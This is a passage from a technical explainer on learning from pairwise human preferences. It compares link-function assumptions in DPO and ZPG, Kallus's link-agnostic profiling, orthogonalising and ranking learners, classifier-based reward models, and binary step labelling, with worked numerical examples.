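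However, the linear judges were also noisier. On HalfCheetah, the slope of the link at zero was 0.00075 for the logistic judges and 0.0005 for the linear ones. On Hopper, the slopes were 0.00025 and 0.0002. If one HalfCheetah run is better by 100 points, a logistic judge picks it 57 per cent of the time and a linear judge 55 per cent. A majority of 101 judges picks the worse run about 7 per cent of the time with logistic judges and 16 per cent with linear ones. The linear judges were less reliable for every gap below about 860 points on HalfCheetah and 1,780 points on Hopper.

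The evolution strategy assumes no link, so it provides a rough check on how much the extra noise mattered. On Hopper it lost 415 points under the linear judges, more than the 248 ZPG lost, and a wrong link cannot explain that loss. On HalfCheetah it gained 55 points, so the extra noise does not seem to hurt every method. ZPG's decline probably reflects both the noise and the wrong link, in unknown proportions. Rerunning ZPG on the linear judges with the correct linear conversion would separate the two effects.

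The mismatch could plausibly do significant harm to training on HalfCheetah. If ZPG uses the logistic judges' β of 0.003 when the judges are linear, it underestimates small gaps by a third and estimates a gap of 900 points as 981. Once the gap passes 1,000 points, all the judges agree and the estimate is infinite unless the software caps it. Both algorithms used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates by their recent size, so a uniform error would mostly cancel, but these errors vary with the size of the gap and would remain.

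The difference in noise was much larger in a further experiment on a five-by-five grid, where random disturbances sometimes changed the agent's moves. A 1-point advantage won 73 per cent of votes from the logistic judges and 52 per cent from the linear ones. Under the linear judges, ZPG reached about the same final return as Sign-SZPO, but more slowly. It might have been slower because it used the wrong link, which would convert 52 per cent of votes into a gap of only 0.08 points.

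When outcomes are random, taking the majority of many judges on each pair loses the linear link's ability to average correctly, because the majority's choice probability follows a steep S-curve even if each judge's is linear. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky policy, the risky one won 55.8 per cent of individual votes from judges with a linear slope of 1/24. If 101 such judges vote on each pair, it wins the majority on only 36 per cent of pairs. A developer with linear judges should therefore add up the individual votes across all pairs before deciding which policy won.

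Sign-SZPO discards the scale of utility, and each update extracts only one bit of information. It also needs judges to be available throughout training, since every new policy needs new votes. But it is simple to run, and in these tests it performed about as well as ZPG did when ZPG was given the correct link.

### Why an unknown link leaves one number to learn

Kallus starts from a fixed set of comparisons between chatbot answers. As in the derivation of DPO, let q be the new model and q₀ the reference model, and let

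z = log(q(y₁)/q₀(y₁)) − log(q(y₂)/q₀(y₂)).

For the best model under a penalty of strength τ, the utility difference is τz, so people choose the first answer with probability F(τz). DPO uses the logistic curve for F. Kallus leaves F unknown and writes the probability as G(z), where G can be any curve that increases from 0 to 1 and absorbs the constant τ. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice probability only through one number, z.

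The learner has to find a chatbot whose z explains the votes through some increasing curve. If z works, so does 2z with a curve half as steep, so the votes don't determine how far the chatbot should move from the reference model. Kallus therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed budget for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After training, the developer scales all the changes in log-probability up or down until the chatbot uses exactly that budget. This step needs only prompts, not more votes. For a chatbot that writes one token at a time, the developer can approximate this scaling by mixing its token scores with the reference model's.

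If the budget is fixed, knowing utilities up to scale is enough to find the best policy. But the developer has to set the budget without knowing how much utility a larger one would add. The comparisons must also be varied enough for the identification theorem described earlier to apply, and the theorem requires prompts with at least three possible answers.

### Three ways to learn without the curve

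Kallus proposes three learners, which adapt the econometric methods to neural networks.

**Profiling** follows Cosslett. For each candidate chatbot, it sorts the comparisons by z and fits the best increasing curve to the outcomes. Suppose five comparisons, in order of rising z, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means that the first answer won. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the fit averages them, giving probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 and a likelihood of 0.25. Under a second candidate, the same comparisons sort to give outcomes 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The fit then averages the first three, and the likelihood is 4/27, or about 0.15, so profiling ranks the first candidate higher.

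Kallus proves that profiling converges to the best policy but gives no convergence rate. Profiling is also hard to optimise, because the likelihood depends only on the order of the z values and changes abruptly when two of them swap places.

**Orthogonalising** is closer to Klein and Spady's method. It estimates the win rate at each value of z by averaging the outcomes of comparisons with similar z, then uses that smooth curve in the training loss. Kallus designs the loss so that a small error in the curve has only a second-order effect on the policy, so an error of 0.1 in the curve contributes an error of roughly 0.01 to the policy. If the true curve is smooth enough, estimating it does not slow the rate of learning.

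Because the smooth curve does not have to increase, a chatbot with the sign of every z reversed fits the votes equally well with a falling curve. That chatbot would rank the worst answers highest, so the learner has to check afterwards whether higher z goes with more wins, and flip the sign if it doesn't.

**Ranking** adapts Han's method and needs no curve at all. It trains the chatbot so that comparisons won by the first answer have higher z than comparisons won by the second. The exact objective counts correctly ordered pairs of comparisons, which gradient methods cannot optimise, so Kallus uses a smooth substitute. If zᵢ is now the winner's term minus the loser's in comparison i, the loss is

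log(1 + exp(−(zᵢ + zⱼ)))

for every two comparisons i and j in a training batch. DPO's version is log(1 + exp(−zᵢ)), with one comparison at a time. Suppose one vote is an upset with zⱼ = −0.5 and another has zᵢ = 2. DPO penalises the upset heavily, but the sum of 1.5 shows that the two comparisons are in the right order relative to each other, so the ranking loss on that pair is small.

The guarantees for ranking and orthogonalising can differ widely. When the set of possible chatbots is simple, the error falls almost as fast as 1/√n for both, where n is the number of comparisons. For one richer class, Kallus's bounds fall as n^(−1/4) for orthogonalising and n^(−1/12) for ranking. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for orthogonalising and 4,096 times as many for ranking. These are upper bounds, so ranking may do better in practice. The ranking bound also applies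 to the exact count of ordered pairs, not to the smooth substitute, which reintroduces a logistic curve and can lose accuracy when the real link has a different shape.

All three guarantees assume that the chatbot can represent the best policy. If it cannot, the three learners can arrive at different approximations.

### Tests with a link that gradually departs from the logistic

Kallus first compared the learners on an artificial problem with ten possible answers to each prompt. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and there were 1,000 runs. Simulated voters followed the link

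F(Δ) = ½L(4(Δ − s)) + ½L(4(Δ + s)),

where L is the standard logistic curve and s runs from 0 to 1.5. This is how people would vote if half of them had a bias of s towards the first answer and the other half had the same bias towards the second. At s = 0 the link is exactly logistic. At larger values it has a nearly flat stretch around zero.

At s = 0, all the methods earned high average reward for the same divergence budget. As s grew, DPO's reward fell. The ranking learner withstood small departures, but its reward also fell, which Kallus attributes to its logistic substitute. Profiling did less well overall but was hardly affected by s. Orthogonalising had the highest reward at every value of s.

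Raising s both changes the shape of the voters' link and makes their votes noisier. An advantage of 1 unit wins 98 per cent of votes at s = 0 but only 56 per cent at s = 1.5. However, all the methods were tested on the same kind of voter at each value of s, and the steady results for profiling suggest that noise alone had a limited effect. These tests therefore separate the effects of noise and link more clearly than the robot experiments do.

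The test is less informative about the choice between linear and logistic links. A link that is flattest in the middle is very different from either, and independent errors with a shared distribution cannot produce it, because they always make the curve steepest at zero. A linear link is similar to the logistic one for closely matched pairs, so it might harm DPO much less than the largest values of s did.

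A second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 600 million parameters. Kallus took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and generated two answers to each. A separate reward model scored the answers, and simulated voters chose between them using a similar family of links. Each training run was short, with 400 comparisons split into 25 updates of 16. Kallus then measured the average reward on 64 prompts at a divergence budget of 0.5, and repeated the experiment four times.

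As in the artificial problem, the methods performed about equally under the logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the link departed from it. Among the new learners, however, ranking was now the most stable and the other two were noisier. Kallus describes the experiment as small and advises reading its results qualitatively. To keep training stable, the profiling and orthogonalising versions mixed a 5 per cent share of the logistic curve into their estimated curve, so they still relied slightly on an assumed link.

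These methods keep more information than Sign-SZPO because they recover the relative sizes of utility gaps. Their main drawback is complexity. DPO needs one loss function, while profiling repeatedly refits a curve and orthogonalising has to store past comparisons and check its sign. Ranking is the easiest to add to existing software, but its error bound can shrink much more slowly than the one for orthogonalising.

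### Reward models that only need the right order

Often, only the order of a reward model's scores matters, as when the scores are used to pick which of a chatbot's answers to show. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough for this. They call a reward model that ranks answers correctly "order consistent" and show that the Bradley–Terry model is not the only way to train one.

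One alternative is to use an ordinary binary classifier. Each comparison becomes two training examples, with the winning answer labeled 1 and the losing answer labeled 0, and the classifier learns to predict the label of a single answer. Its output serves as the reward. If the classifier scores the winner above 1/2 and the loser below 1/2, it has ordered the pair correctly. Every wrongly ordered pair therefore contains at least one misclassified answer, so reducing classification errors lowers the upper bound on ordering errors.

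With unlimited data, the classifier learns each answer's probability of winning against the opponents it faced. If those opponents come from the same distribution for every answer to a prompt, this probability is the Borda score. The Borda score ranks the answers correctly under any strictly increasing link, as long as people agree on the utilities.

The classifier can rank answers in the wrong order when some face stronger opponents than others, because it does not account for the opponent in each comparison. Suppose people follow a logistic link with β = 1. An answer with a utility of 2 that always faces others with a utility of 2 wins half the time, while an answer with a utility of 1 that always faces one with a utility of 0 wins 73 per cent of the time. The classifier therefore scores the worse answer higher. A Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of opponents and would rank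 the two correctly, provided that other comparisons connect the two groups. Omitting this adjustment makes the classifier simpler, but it matters when a developer deliberately pairs answers of similar quality.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs across six base language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise. They report that classifiers were effective reward models and can use a wider range of existing software than the Bradley–Terry loss. Their argument applies to choosing among finished answers. Training a chatbot under a divergence penalty depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, so an increasing transformation of the rewards can change the result.

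### Labelling every step +1 or −1

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses an even simpler rule for trajectories. It gives every step of the preferred trajectory a reward of +1 and every step of the rejected one −1, then passes the labelled data to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The rule needs no link or separate reward model.

They prove that these labels minimize the loss when rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no combination of state and action appears twice in the data. Under any increasing link, and any loss that falls as the predicted probability of the observed choice rises, the loss on each comparison is lowest when the winner's return exceeds the loser's by as much as possible. Since no step is shared, the learner can maximize this gap for every comparison independently. For trajectories of 50 steps, the winner then has a return of 50 and the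 loser −50.

Those labels fit the recorded choices perfectly but contain almost no information about utility. A pair that people would split 51 to 49 gets the same labels as one they would split 99 to 1. The rule also labels every step by the outcome, so if a robot walks well for 49 steps and then falls, all 50 steps get −1.

The reinforcement learning algorithm has to correct for this by combining similar steps from different trajectories. Xu and colleagues note that when the same step appears repeatedly, its effective label is the average of its binary labels. A step that appears in the preferred trajectory 70 per cent of the time therefore gets an effective reward of 0.4. In general, the reward is 2p − 1, where p is the share of the step's appearances that are in the preferred trajectory. The reward is therefore linear in a win rate, like IPO's target. Whether it is also linear in utility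 depends on how people choose and on which trajectories appear together.

On D4RL, a standard set of robot-control tasks, Xu and colleagues found that algorithms trained on the binary labels often performed about as well as the same algorithms trained on the true rewards. The label-trained algorithms also beat recent preference-based methods in most cases. These results suggest that crude rewards can be enough when a task mainly requires copying and recombining good stretches of behavior. An agent that has to weigh a small chance of a large gain against a safe result would need information about reward size, which the labels discard.

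### One utility difference still drives the choice

All of these methods still assume that choices depend on a single utility difference. They drop the formula that turns this difference into a probability, but most still assume that the same curve applies to every pair.

That assumption fails when attention is uneven. In Xing's earlier example, A is the best answer and C the worst. A wins 60 per cent of votes against both B and C, but B wins 88 per cent against C. If voters judge each pair equally often, the exact version of Han's ranking method puts B above A. Ranking A first would make A's lead over C the largest of the three gaps, although voters are far more decisive between B and C. Putting B first lets the method match that strong majority, but contradicts the weaker majority for A over B.

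Manski's method gets this case right, since the order A, B, C agrees with the majority in every pair. It ignores the size of each majority, which uneven attention distorts. A developer who suspects that some flaws are much easier to notice than others has a reason to use only the direction of each majority, even though this makes learning slower and doesn't show how strong the preferences are.

A bias shared by all the voters, such as the taste for bullet points mentioned earlier, is harder to avoid, because every method here treats it as part of an answer's utility. Sign-SZPO would move the policy towards bullet points, and a classifier would score them highly. Nash learning does not assume a single utility and allows cyclic preferences, but it would also favour bullet points.
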